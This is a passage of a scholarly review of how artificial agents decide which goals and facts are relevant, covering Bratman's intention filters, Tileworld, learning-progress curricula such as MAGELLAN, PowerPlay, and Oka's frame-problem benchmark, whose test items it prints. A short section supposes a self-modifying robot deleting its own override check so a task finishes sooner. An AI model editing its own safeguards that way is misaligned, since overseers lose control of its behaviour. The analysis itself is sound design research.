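The biological argument is more ambitious, because it is meant to separate machines from even the simplest organisms. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. An engine block is designed to drive a car. It can also serve as a paperweight or the chassis of a tractor, its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack open coconuts. Nobody can list all the uses in advance or deduce the coconut use from the paperweight use.

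According to Roli and his co-authors, an algorithm works only within an ontology that somebody has defined. A planning program could find that the block can be used to break coconuts if its ontology included the block's hard, sharp corners, a rule that such corners break breakable things, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. But they argue that this would not be a new discovery. A robot that moves about at random might bump into the block and register that it is hard, but it could not determine that hardness will help with the coconut and that having pushed the block to the left will not. If the solution needs several such steps, and none brings measurable progress before the last, the robot can only succeed by luck.

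*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) contrasts organisms with algorithms using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm exists in a "small world" that consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Every problem in that small world has a defined starting state, a target and a set of possible steps. The algorithm cannot switch to another frame of reference, because its world contains only one. Jaeger concludes that the problem of relevance never arises for algorithms.

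The argument about goals rests on a claim about living things. A cell makes the enzymes that make its other parts, and those parts keep the enzymes working. Biologists call this autopoiesis. Because a cell must keep rebuilding itself or die, some things are good for it and others bad, and this gives it a goal that nobody assigned. A program does not have to do anything to keep existing, and somebody can store it, delete it and load it again. Jaeger allows that a program may select among tasks without human intervention, but holds that its goals always come ultimately from a person or organisation outside it.

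What organisms do instead is called "relevance realization". Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, present it as a problem throughout cognitive science. Vervaeke later developed the idea with Jaeger. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare relevance to biological fitness. Just as no trait makes an organism fit in every environment, no feature of the world matters in every situation, so there can be no general theory of which things are relevant, only of how agents keep finding them.

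The proposed mechanism is opponent processing, in which an agent keeps adjusting the balance between competing strategies. It trades off exploring against exploiting what it knows, general methods against specialised ones, and concentrating on one thing against spreading its attention. The laboratory robot might spend most of its day on the samples and a little looking round the room. If its readings began to drift for no known reason, it would look round more until it found the cause, and then return to the samples.

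It seems that a program could do everything in this description. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier version of the theory treats the process as an iterative algorithm, but they now claim that no algorithm can capture all of it. This is partly because of a regress like the one Dreyfus described: a program must pick out the relevant features before it can define a set of possibilities to search or choose a heuristic for searching it.

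### Replies to the biological argument

Even if nobody can list every use of an engine block, a program may still be able to find a new one. Nobody can list every prime number either, but a short program can test whether any given number is prime. Roli and his co-authors would answer that any use the program can work out was already implicit in its ontology. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also knows beforehand that hard corners break things, so the same objection should rule out the person's discovery too.

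The answer depends largely on what counts as a predefined ontology. A digital camera records only the brightness and colour of points, and in that sense its ontology is fixed. But a program can learn from its pictures to distinguish cups from spoons without anyone defining either in terms of points. Human eyes also have a fixed set of receptors. Roli and his co-authors reply to this objection that a learning program's ontology is still implicit in its training set-up, and that its designers choose the function it tries to maximise. That may be true, but such a limit could still allow any concept the robot will ever need. Their coconut example also assumes a robot that knows almost nothing. A robot that had used hammers before would have a reason to try hard objects first.

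The regress would also stop organisms from deciding what is relevant if nothing ended it. Jaeger's example of how they escape it is a bacterium, which has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. Natural selection determined these mechanisms, as training determines what a neural network responds to. If an inherited starting point is enough for the bacterium, it is not clear why a trained one could not be enough for a machine.

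Roli and his co-authors also state that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so none of its actions come from its own internal history. A contributor to the forum LessWrong replied, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, that a language model has plenty of internal history in its trained parameters and the text it has already processed. This seems right, since any program with memory can respond differently to the same input at different times.

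Jaeger accepts that programs can emulate self-producing systems, though he thinks the emulation would always be incomplete. Roli and his co-authors grant that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it left out, but they object that the process would never end. A self-modifying agent could still make such extensions whenever it needed them. It would never reach a final model of the world, but on their account organisms never reach one either.

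The remaining claim is about where goals come from. It is plausible that today's programs have no stake in their own survival and that people supply the objectives on which their other goals depend. However, this leaves the admission and ranking questions open. If the chemists have given the robot the final goal of accurate measurement, the robot still has to work out which other goals would serve that one, and the fact that it isn't alive does not show that it will do so badly. Roli and his co-authors anticipate the objection that nobody may be able to tell a good imitation of agency from real agency. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, but this does not help a designer who wants to know what a machine will do.

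### A test with ten facts

Arguments about what algorithms can do in principle do not reveal how well existing ones cope. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a task for language models. The prompt tells the model that it is a guide in a city and lists ten facts:

- There is an old café on the street.
- A car has broken down and is parked on the street.
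- Children are playing in the square.
- The windows of a distant building have started flashing.
- It is sunny, but light rain is likely in the afternoon.
- A shopping mall is giving away ice cream.
- An apartment building could collapse at any moment.
- Ambulances are coming and going from a hospital.
- Trains are running late.
- Mimosa is in bloom in a park.

A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to state which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt also includes two changes: construction has closed the path near the café, and the visitor now wants to take a train to a museum after the library. The train delays had little to do with walking to the library, but they matter now that the goal has changed.

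Oka ran five trials on each of 13 model conditions, one of which was a compressed version of another. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth 10 points each, including how well the model selected relevant information and responded to the update.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 | Range over five trials |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
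| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi-3, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 | 19 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0 |

The four large commercial models did far better than the small open ones, but ChatGPT-4o treated the flashing windows differently from one trial to the next.

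These scores are weak evidence. ChatGPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others, though without seeing the models' names, and Oka did not check its grades against human ones. The two versions of Phi-3 and the two of TinyLlama each repeated the same answer in all five trials, so for them five trials amount to one. Oka describes the two Phi-3 versions' answers as having the same content on the surface, yet the grader gave one 28 points and the other 19. The prompt contains no map, so a model could only write a sensible-sounding route, not work out an actual one. Newer models have replaced all four commercial ones.

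A more basic limitation is that the prompt already contains the facts that matter. Oka's models had to sort a list of ten items and could examine each one, whereas Dennett's robots had to find one relevant fact among everything they knew. Han and colleagues' skill libraries come closer to the robots' task, because a model had to open a skill before it could use it.

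## Limiting the goals considered by prior commitments

One of the oldest practical answers to the admission question is to let existing plans rule out most new options before the agent weighs them. For example, an agent that has already decided how to spend the afternoon has far fewer options to think about.

Bratman (1987), a philosopher of action, developed the idea as an account of human intentions. People settle many things in advance because deliberation takes time and others need to know what to expect of them. They usually do this with partial plans, which specify an end and leave the means for later. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of planning to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan poses the problem of how to get to the airport, and an option is relevant if it would help solve that problem. Taking the afternoon limousine would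 help, but it is inadmissible because he also plans to meet a friend that afternoon. He therefore compares only a taxi and a bus after the meeting, on speed, convenience and cost, and never considers the many other things he could do on a Sunday.

Plans save effort only if the agent does not keep reconsidering them. Someone who reconsidered every hour whether to fly home would gain nothing from having decided. It can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection, because reflection itself takes effort.

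### From a plan to a decision

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for the part of a machine that decides what to do:

1. Two components propose options. A means-end reasoner suggests ways to fill in existing plans, and an opportunity analyser suggests responses to changes in the environment.
2. A compatibility filter checks each option against the existing plans and passes the compatible ones on to deliberation.
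3. In parallel, an override mechanism checks for conditions that deserve special attention. If an incompatible option meets one of them, it also goes to deliberation, and the intention it conflicts with is open to reconsideration. The agent ignores all other incompatible options.
4. Deliberation weighs the remaining options against one another.
5. The chosen option becomes an intention and joins the plans, which then filter later options.

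The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or there is no reason to have it. It might check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. A filter this simple may be "leaky", letting incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking compatible ones.

Suppose the laboratory robot plans to weigh a batch of samples from two o'clock until four and report the results by five. At half past two, the means-end reasoner proposes fetching more vials while the balance settles. This fits the plan, so the filter passes it to deliberation. The filter removes a proposal to practise with the pipette, because that would occupy the arm. Then a 100-gram reference weight reads 100.2 grams, and the opportunity analyser proposes recalibrating the balance. That would interrupt the weighing, but the designers have made any error above 0.1%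 an override condition, so the robot deliberates about it anyway. Recalibration takes half an hour, and the robot must then spend two hours weighing the whole batch again. It can still finish at five, so it changes its plan.

The robot never considers filling every beaker to the same height because neither component proposes it. The filter would not rule it out, since doing this at six o'clock would be compatible with the plan. The answer to the admission question therefore depends largely on the opportunity analyser, which has to pick out the changes that matter. Bratman and colleagues list the design of such a procedure among the unsolved problems.

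The override can also go wrong. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it does not. In their example, a robot called Rosie arrives to replace the picture tube in a computer terminal. If Rosie finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast off, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning a knob is much cheaper than replacing a tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, and repair is only slightly better than replacement, comparing the two may take more effort than it saves. Rosie might also find a spare tube of a different type and boldly fit the one it brought. That is a mistake only if the spare is better by enough to outweigh the effort of comparing them.

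No override can trigger in exactly the cases where deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change. To do so, it would need the result of that deliberation in advance, and the agent might as well adopt the new option without deliberating.

### How often to reconsider

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation for testing such designs. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a number of points and may take several tiles to fill. New holes appear while the agent works, so it must repeatedly decide whether to keep filling its current hole or switch to a new one. The grid is an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

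The agent can deliberate simply by choosing the hole with the highest score, or it can estimate a "likely value" for each hole *h*:

*LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ))*

Here *dist(a, h)* is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles *tᵢ* needed to fill it. The override uses a simpler test. A new hole goes to deliberation only if its score exceeds the current hole's by more than a threshold *v*, so a low enough *v* lets every hole through.

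For example, suppose the agent is heading for a 6-point hole four steps away. The hole needs two tiles, which are one and two steps from it, so its likely value is 6 / (4 + 2 + 4), or 0.6. Then a 5-point hole appears one step from the agent, and the only tile it needs is one step from that hole. Its likely value is 5 / (1 + 2), about 1.7, so deliberation would favour it. But with a threshold of zero, the agent never deliberates about the new hole, because its score of 5 is less than 6.

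Missing such a hole is acceptable only if the filter saves enough effort. Pollack and Ringuette note that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple, and applying one short formula to a few holes takes little work. Filtering is easier to justify for an agent like the laboratory robot, whose options take longer to compare.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a variant of Tileworld to test how often an agent should reconsider its intentions. They replaced the override with a timer. Cautious agents reconsidered at every time step, bold agents only after completing their current intention, and others after a fixed number of steps. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, but the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

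A timer ignores what has changed, however. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that an override sensitive to the agent's circumstances should beat any fixed interval. An agent aiming for a valuable hole has no reason to reconsider when a much less valuable one appears, however long it has been since it last deliberated. But an override that compared the overall desirability of two options would cost nearly as much as deliberation. Cariani therefore proposes comparing only features that the agent can assess at almost no cost. A new option triggers the override if it beats the current one by a large enough margin on at least one such feature *dᵢ*:

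*dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ*

Each feature has its own threshold *τᵢ*. In the Tileworld example, the 5-point hole could now trigger the override by being three steps closer, despite its lower score. Cariani has not yet compared the proposal with competing proposals in simulations.

Tileworld is more informative about when to switch between goals than about which goals to consider, because its designers decided that the agent should fill holes, and every new opportunity is another hole.

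### New goals from unexpected observations

In goal-driven autonomy, an agent whose observations do not match its expectations tries to explain the mismatch, formulates a goal in response, and decides how that goal fits with its existing goals. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced the framework in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). They tested the agent in a Navy training simulation and found that each component contributed to its performance.

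Most unexpected events do not call for a new goal. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, give the example of a roommate's loud music, which is a problem for someone revising for an exam but not for someone doing laundry. In their definition, an unexpected fact *d* is a problem if it meets two conditions:

- No plan can achieve one of the agent's existing goals without first eliminating *d*.
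- The agent's explanation traces *d* to a cause that was not among its goals.

They tested this distinction with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. The vehicle expects mines in two known areas of a shipping lane. A mine outside the lane is unexpected but harmless to ships, so the vehicle leaves it alone. A mine in the lane between the two areas is a problem, so the vehicle adds the goal of removing it.

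The experiment compared this selective agent with a baseline agent that ignored all unexpected mines and an eager agent that tried to clear every one it met. Six ships set off through the lane between 0 and 2 simulated seconds after the vehicle, and the researchers averaged ten runs for each scenario. With no head start, few ships got through with any of the agents. With a head start of 0.5 or 1 second, the selective and eager agents performed almost identically when mines were sparse. They differed by two ships at medium and high densities, where the eager agent lost time clearing harmless mines.

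The selective agent decided which mines mattered by matching the situation to stored explanation patterns, which Kondrakunta and colleagues had written by hand for this domain. Without a matching pattern, the agent would treat even a serious threat as harmless. The method also forms new goals only when something unexpected happens. If the laboratory robot learns to operate the spectrometer exactly as planned, it forms no new goal, however useful the instrument might be.

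### A signed stack of goals

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes commitments for agents that improve themselves. Each agent has a signed stack of five goals, and lower layers may narrow the higher ones but not override them. The goals are also versioned, so any change leaves a record. For the laboratory robot, the stack might look like this:

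| Layer | Yang's description | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| G₀ | Immutable safety constitution | Never open the poisons cabinet unless a chemist is present |
| G₁ | Founding mission | Supply accurate measurements |
| G₂ | Owner's goal | Measure solvents before powders |
| G₃ | Improvement objective derived from experience | Halve the pipetting error |
| G₄ | Current task | Finish today's batch |

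When the owner has set no new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal on its own if the subgoal stays within the existing goals, needs no new permissions, has measurable success criteria and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The robot could decide to practise pipetting water for 20 minutes each evening for two weeks. It could not decide to learn the chemists' habits from the security cameras, because that would require a new permission. The owner must always approve changes to the founding mission.

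Yang describes a design and reports no implementation, so there is no evidence yet about how many useful goals the rules would block or how many harmful ones they would admit. Some goals are also hard to classify. Once the robot has a spectrometer, it could test the tap water every morning. This might count as part of supplying accurate measurements, since impure water can spoil a solution, or as a new mission that nobody requested. No goal in the table would stop the robot from switching off the extractor fans to finish sooner if it already has permission to use the building controls.

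### Revising the filter after an upgrade

Designers choose override conditions, explanation patterns and goal layers to suit an agent's present abilities. The robot's override list includes reference weights, but it has no condition for solvent contamination that only the new spectrometer can detect.

Cariani's proposal has the same difficulty. It compares a new option only with an existing commitment that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the plan contains no answer to that question, the option is not admitted until ordinary planning reaches it. The robot has never had a plan for what to investigate with a spectrometer, so the override cannot admit any such goal. A goal of this kind is admitted only if it serves a plan the robot already has.

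The right thresholds change as well. Suppose deliberating about an option takes *c* minutes, has a probability *p* of changing the plan, and saves *b* minutes when it does. It is then worthwhile on average if:

*p × b > c*

If *p* is 5%, *b* is 30 and *c* is 2, the expected saving is 1.5 minutes, which is less than *c*, so the robot should not deliberate. A faster processor that halves *c* to 1 makes deliberation worthwhile. But if the same upgrade adds so many poor options that *p* falls to 0.5%, the expected saving is only 0.15 minutes, and the robot should still ignore the option. An upgrade may therefore call for more reconsideration or less.

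In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it noticed too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it noticed too many missed opportunities. But fruitless deliberation is easier to notice than a good option the agent never considered, so an agent that learned only from what it noticed would tend to become too bold. It could correct for this by deliberating about a random 2% of the options it would normally reject and recording how often this changed its plan. Even then, it would learn nothing about options that neither of its proposing components generated.

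Letting the agent revise its own override also removes a separation Bratman relies on, between the designers who justify a strategy and the machine that follows it. He considers a person who follows a habit because it has good results overall, but can see that following it this time would be a mistake. Sticking to the habit seems irrational, so he holds that people should reconsider a plan when doing so is obviously worthwhile, unless they have reason to distrust their own judgement. For machines, he conjectures that designers can install whichever strategy works best in the long run, even if it sometimes keeps the machine to a plan that is obviously worse than an alternative. The separation between designer and machine makes these two positions consistent.

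A self-modifying agent does both. Formal results on goal retention concern its final goals, but the override is only a means, so an agent with stable final goals may still have reason to change the override. The robot might, for example, delete the condition about reference weights because recalibration keeps delaying the batch. Yang would keep permissions and the tests for accepting changes outside the agent's control. If the designers protected the override list in the same way, the robot could not delete that condition, but it also could not add one for contaminated solvents, which would have to wait until somebody noticed it was missing.

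## Choosing goals by learning progress

In the designs so far, an agent adopts a new goal only if the goal serves an existing plan or responds to a surprise. Some researchers instead build agents that set themselves goals for practice, much as children do when they play. These agents favour the goals at which they are improving fastest.

### Agents that set their own goals

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent represents, generates, pursues and masters its own goals. Each goal consists of a compact description and a function that measures progress towards it, which the agent needs to tell good attempts from bad ones. The laboratory robot might set itself the goal "50 millilitres of water in the beaker", with a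 function that checks whether the water weighs 50 grams.

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer defines the reward, but an autotelic agent rewards itself for reaching its own goals.

The agent still has to rank its goals because it doesn't have time to master them all. Some are trivial, some are impossible, and others will become possible only after the agent has learned something simpler.

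One approach is to prefer novel goals, meaning those unlike anything the agent has achieved before. This spreads practice widely, but an outcome can be new without being controllable. For example, the robot makes a puddle of a different shape every time it spills water, and it could spend months failing to reproduce those shapes.

Another approach is to prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent sometimes achieves and sometimes doesn't. Colas and colleagues point out that chance can produce the same mix of success and failure. If a drawer's latch jams at random half the time, a robot will open the drawer on about 50% of attempts however long it practises, so opening the drawer will always count as a goal of intermediate difficulty.

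Learning progress avoids both mistakes. Let *Pₜ(g)* be the probability that the agent achieves goal *g* after *t* practice episodes. Its learning progress over the next *k* episodes is:

*LP(g) = Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g)*

The agent cannot observe its future success rate, so most methods assume that progress will continue at its recent rate:

*LP(g) ≈ Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)*

Learning progress is about zero for the puddles and the drawer, and also for anything the robot already does perfectly. Many methods use its absolute value, so that the agent also returns to goals it has become worse at. For example, learning to pour might change how the robot moves its wrist and make it drop trays.

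### How MAGELLAN estimates progress

Measuring success rates takes many test episodes when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals, testing each once after every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 times as many episodes as the practice itself. An agent could instead record only the results of its practice, but it would miss improvements that carry over from one goal to another, as when learning to grow tomatoes helps with carrots. Designers can group similar goals by hand, but they have to know beforehand which goals are similar.

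Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use a language model to predict success rates from the wording of the goals. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The agent attempts a goal *g*, and the program stores the goal with its outcome *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps the latest 5,000 results.
2. A competence estimator *C*, made of a small language model and an extra output network, reads the description of a goal and predicts the probability of success. Training on the stored results adjusts its parameters *θ* to reduce the average of *−[r log C(g) + (1 − r) log(1 − C(g))]*. If the estimator predicts 0.9, this penalty is about 0.1 when the agent succeeds and 2.3 when it fails.
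3. The program saves the parameters each time it updates the estimator, and keeps the latest 100 versions.
4. To estimate absolute learning progress, it compares the newest version with the oldest one it has kept: *ALP(g) = |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|*.
5. It usually selects the next goal with probability proportional to this difference, but sometimes picks any goal at random. The share of random choices falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

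The estimator can make predictions for goals the agent has never tried, because the language model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways.

Suppose the laboratory robot has four goals and has reached the stage where it makes 20% of its choices at random. The differences in the table add up to 0.36, so the probability of choosing goal *g* is *0.2/4 + 0.8 × ALP(g)/0.36*.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Absolute progress | Probability of selection |
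|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour 50 ml of water | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Weigh a powder | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Carry a full tray | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Thread a fine tube into a valve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The robot mostly practises pouring and carrying trays. It may be about to learn how to thread the tube, or the tube may be too wide for the valve, but the success rates are the same in both cases. The robot can find out only when it picks the tube at random. With four goals, this happens once in 20 episodes, but with 25,000 goals it would pick any particular goal at random only once in 125,000 episodes. A large goal space is manageable only if the results for some goals give information about others.

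### The Little-Zoo experiments

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent moves between objects, picks them up and combines them. The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, feeds the plant to a young herbivore to make it grow, and feeds the grown herbivore to a young carnivore. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of objects. Most combinations are impossible because a needed object is missing.

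| Type of goal | Share of goals in the experiments | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

The four baselines also used learning progress, but estimated it differently. Two regularly tested the agent, and two used only its practice results. In each pair, one treated every goal separately and the other used groups the researchers made by hand, including one for all the impossible goals. MAGELLAN's estimates of competence were about as accurate as those based on hand-made groups, and needed no extra test episodes.

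The researchers then used the estimates to train an agent on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. They left out the two baselines that relied on testing, because testing took too much computation, and added one that chose goals uniformly at random. MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups to reach a 90% success rate on all four types of possible goal. The baseline with hand-made groups learned faster because its random exploration picked a group first, which meant it spent much less time on impossible goals.

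The last comparison suggests a weakness in how goals are admitted. About 19.5 million combinations make up the full goal space, and 92% of them are impossible. Gaven and colleagues reduced the impossible share to 80% for the experiments because random exploration otherwise took too long to find goals the agent could make progress on. As an agent gains abilities, pointless combinations may multiply faster than useful ones.

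MAGELLAN learned to recognise many impossible goals. By the end of training, its estimator grouped them partly by which object was missing, such as water or a plant, without having been told that these objects mattered. When the researchers froze the language model, so that its representations of goals could not change, the agent got no further than growing plants. The estimator apparently needed to learn which differences between goals affected the agent's success.

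They also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals that the agent had not practised. The table shows the average error over training:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Hand-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
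| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method with separate records predicts zero for every unfamiliar goal. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because agents trained with it never learned to grow them.

In another test, the researchers took one training run and replaced all its goals with unfamiliar ones at ten different points. When the agent had been making progress on carnivores just before a change, MAGELLAN continued with the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the method with hand-made groups. When the agent had not been making progress on anything, MAGELLAN did no better than separate records. The new goals were new combinations of familiar objects and instructions, so the test is more like giving the laboratory robot unfamiliar powders to weigh than giving it a spectrometer.

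### Practising one goal for the sake of another

Choosing the goal with the fastest progress is not always the best way to learn. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, identify three conditions that together make it optimal, provided the estimates of progress are accurate enough:

- All the goals are equally important.
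- Practising one goal has no immediate effect on performance at any other.
- Practising a goal does not change how much the agent can learn later.

The laboratory robot meets none of these conditions. Accurate measurement matters more than tidy shelves, and steadier pipetting would improve several other skills and let the robot learn new ones.

Their method therefore asks a language model, before training, which goals are likely to help with which others. In simplified form, the score of a goal *m* is:

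*score(m) = LP(m) × (w(m) + α × D(m))*

Here *w(m)* is the goal's own importance, *D(m)* is the estimated benefit to goals the agent has not yet mastered, and *α* sets how much that benefit counts. Suppose the robot's success rate is rising by 0.20 at arranging beakers and by 0.10 at pipetting. Both goals have an importance of 1, but only pipetting helps with other goals, with a *D* of 3. If *α* = 1, arranging beakers scores 0.20 and pipetting scores 0.40. The method also gives some practice time to goals the agent has never achieved, if the skills it has mastered suggest it is ready for them.

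Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. When only one target goal mattered, the full method's average success rate was 44% for entering the dungeon, 17% for collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79% for placing a furnace. The rates for ordinary learning progress were 2%, 0% and 0%. Both methods ended with similar success rates on a fourth target, defeating a skeleton. Agents that practised only the target never achieved any of the four.

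Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The ordinary method gave zero importance to every goal except the target, so it could not distinguish useful preparation from useless practice. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the full method's advantage was smaller. For agents that could reuse learned behaviours as single steps, average success was 31.3% with the full method and 25.5% with ordinary learning progress. For agents without this ability, the two methods ended up about equal.

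*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also reuses behaviours in this way. It addresses the problem that each new goal takes longer to learn as goals become more complex. A language model reaches a difficult goal by combining goals that a simpler controller has already mastered. The controller then learns the whole sequence, which the language model can use as a single step towards harder goals. This shortens later plans but gives the language model more options at each step, so the design limits it to goals the controller is likely to achieve.

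Measuring progress by first attempts can also miss improvement in how quickly an agent learns. The robot might fail its first attempt with every new instrument but need fewer and fewer attempts to master each one. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests tracking performance measured after the agent has had a chance to adapt to the task, but leaves this for future work.

### Adding skills without losing old ones

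An agent that uses absolute learning progress notices forgetting only after it has happened. In the example above, the robot's success with trays had already fallen from 60% to 45% before it went back to practising them. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes an agent that rejects any change to itself that would make it forget a task. PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a modification of the agent's problem solver, until it finds a pair that meets three conditions:

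- The present solver cannot do the new task.
- The modified solver can.
- The modified solver can still do every task learned earlier.

The search favours pairs that have short descriptions and take little time to check, and it accepts the first pair that passes. The new task is therefore roughly the simplest one that the solver cannot yet do. It may also be to do an old task faster or with less memory.

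Checking the last condition is like checking what an action leaves unchanged, where the modification is the action and the old skills are the properties that should stay the same. If the agent retests every old task, adding task number *n* takes *n* − 1 retests, so building a repertoire of *n* tasks takes *n(n − 1)/2*. That is 4,950 retests for 100 tasks and 499,500 for 1,000, not counting retests for modifications that the search tries and rejects.

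Schmidhuber's remedy is to record which parts of the solver each task uses, and to retest only the tasks that use a changed part. If the robot modifies its wrist control, it retests pouring and carrying trays, but not reading labels. This sleeping-dog strategy is much better justified than usual because a program can keep a complete record of which of its components it uses. The robot that moved the tea-cup had no such record of everything the cup touched.

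However, the guarantee covers only the solver. In a changing environment, PowerPlay replays the observations recorded when the agent first did a task and checks that the modified solver would respond with the same actions. The robot could pass this test for carrying trays even if someone had since moved the table. PowerPlay also preserves abilities rather than goals, so it would keep the robot able to order paper strips without determining whether it should keep ordering them.

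*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the method on a small neural network that moved a viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. In one run, the network learned 340 self-generated tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills, and the rest simplified the network. The network had 1,120 adjustable connections and typically used about 600 for a task, but learning a new skill changed only 2.9 on average.

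Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the search for new skills need not slow down in proportion to the number of old ones. The small number of changes is only indirect evidence for this, because the amount of retesting depends on how many tasks use the changed connections. If each task used a random 600 of the 1,120 connections, a change to three of them would affect about 90% of tasks. Retesting is therefore reduced only if the changes are to connections that few tasks use. The sets of connections used for different tasks did become more separate, which should help.

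Schmidhuber also acknowledges that an agent that always takes the easiest new task may put off a difficult one that would be much more valuable, and that new tasks become harder to find as the repertoire grows. He describes a less strict version that may forget some skills if solving its tasks then takes fewer resources overall. That version needs some way to decide which skills it can safely lose.

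### What is learnable and what is worth doing

The skills in the Lugano experiment were sequences of window movements that left the network in a particular internal state. They were new, and the network could learn them, but the experiment did not test whether they were useful. Schmidhuber notes that self-invented tasks may slow the search for solutions to tasks that people set.

Learning progress has the same limitation. The laboratory robot could make steady progress at stacking beakers, and by this measure the activity would be as good as learning to detect contamination. In Pappalardo and colleagues' formula, the importance *w* distinguishes the two activities, but the designers supply it. Other systems use a language model to identify interesting goals.

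Definitions of open-ended learning, which many of these researchers hope to achieve, also leave the value of goals to somebody's judgement. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will eventually produce something else that the observer considers new. They admit that an agent that sets itself the goal of counting to ever higher numbers would count as open-ended to an undemanding observer.

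Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that the observer must be able to learn from the results. Let *ℓ(t, T)* be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product at time *T* after seeing its products up to time *t*. They require two things:

- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T′* such that *ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)*.
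- **Learnability:** if *t < t′ < T*, then *ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)*.

A television showing random noise fails the first requirement once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. One that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise fails the second, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict later ones. But a robot that built increasingly elaborate beaker towers might pass both. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose which features of the products count towards the error and are therefore interesting.

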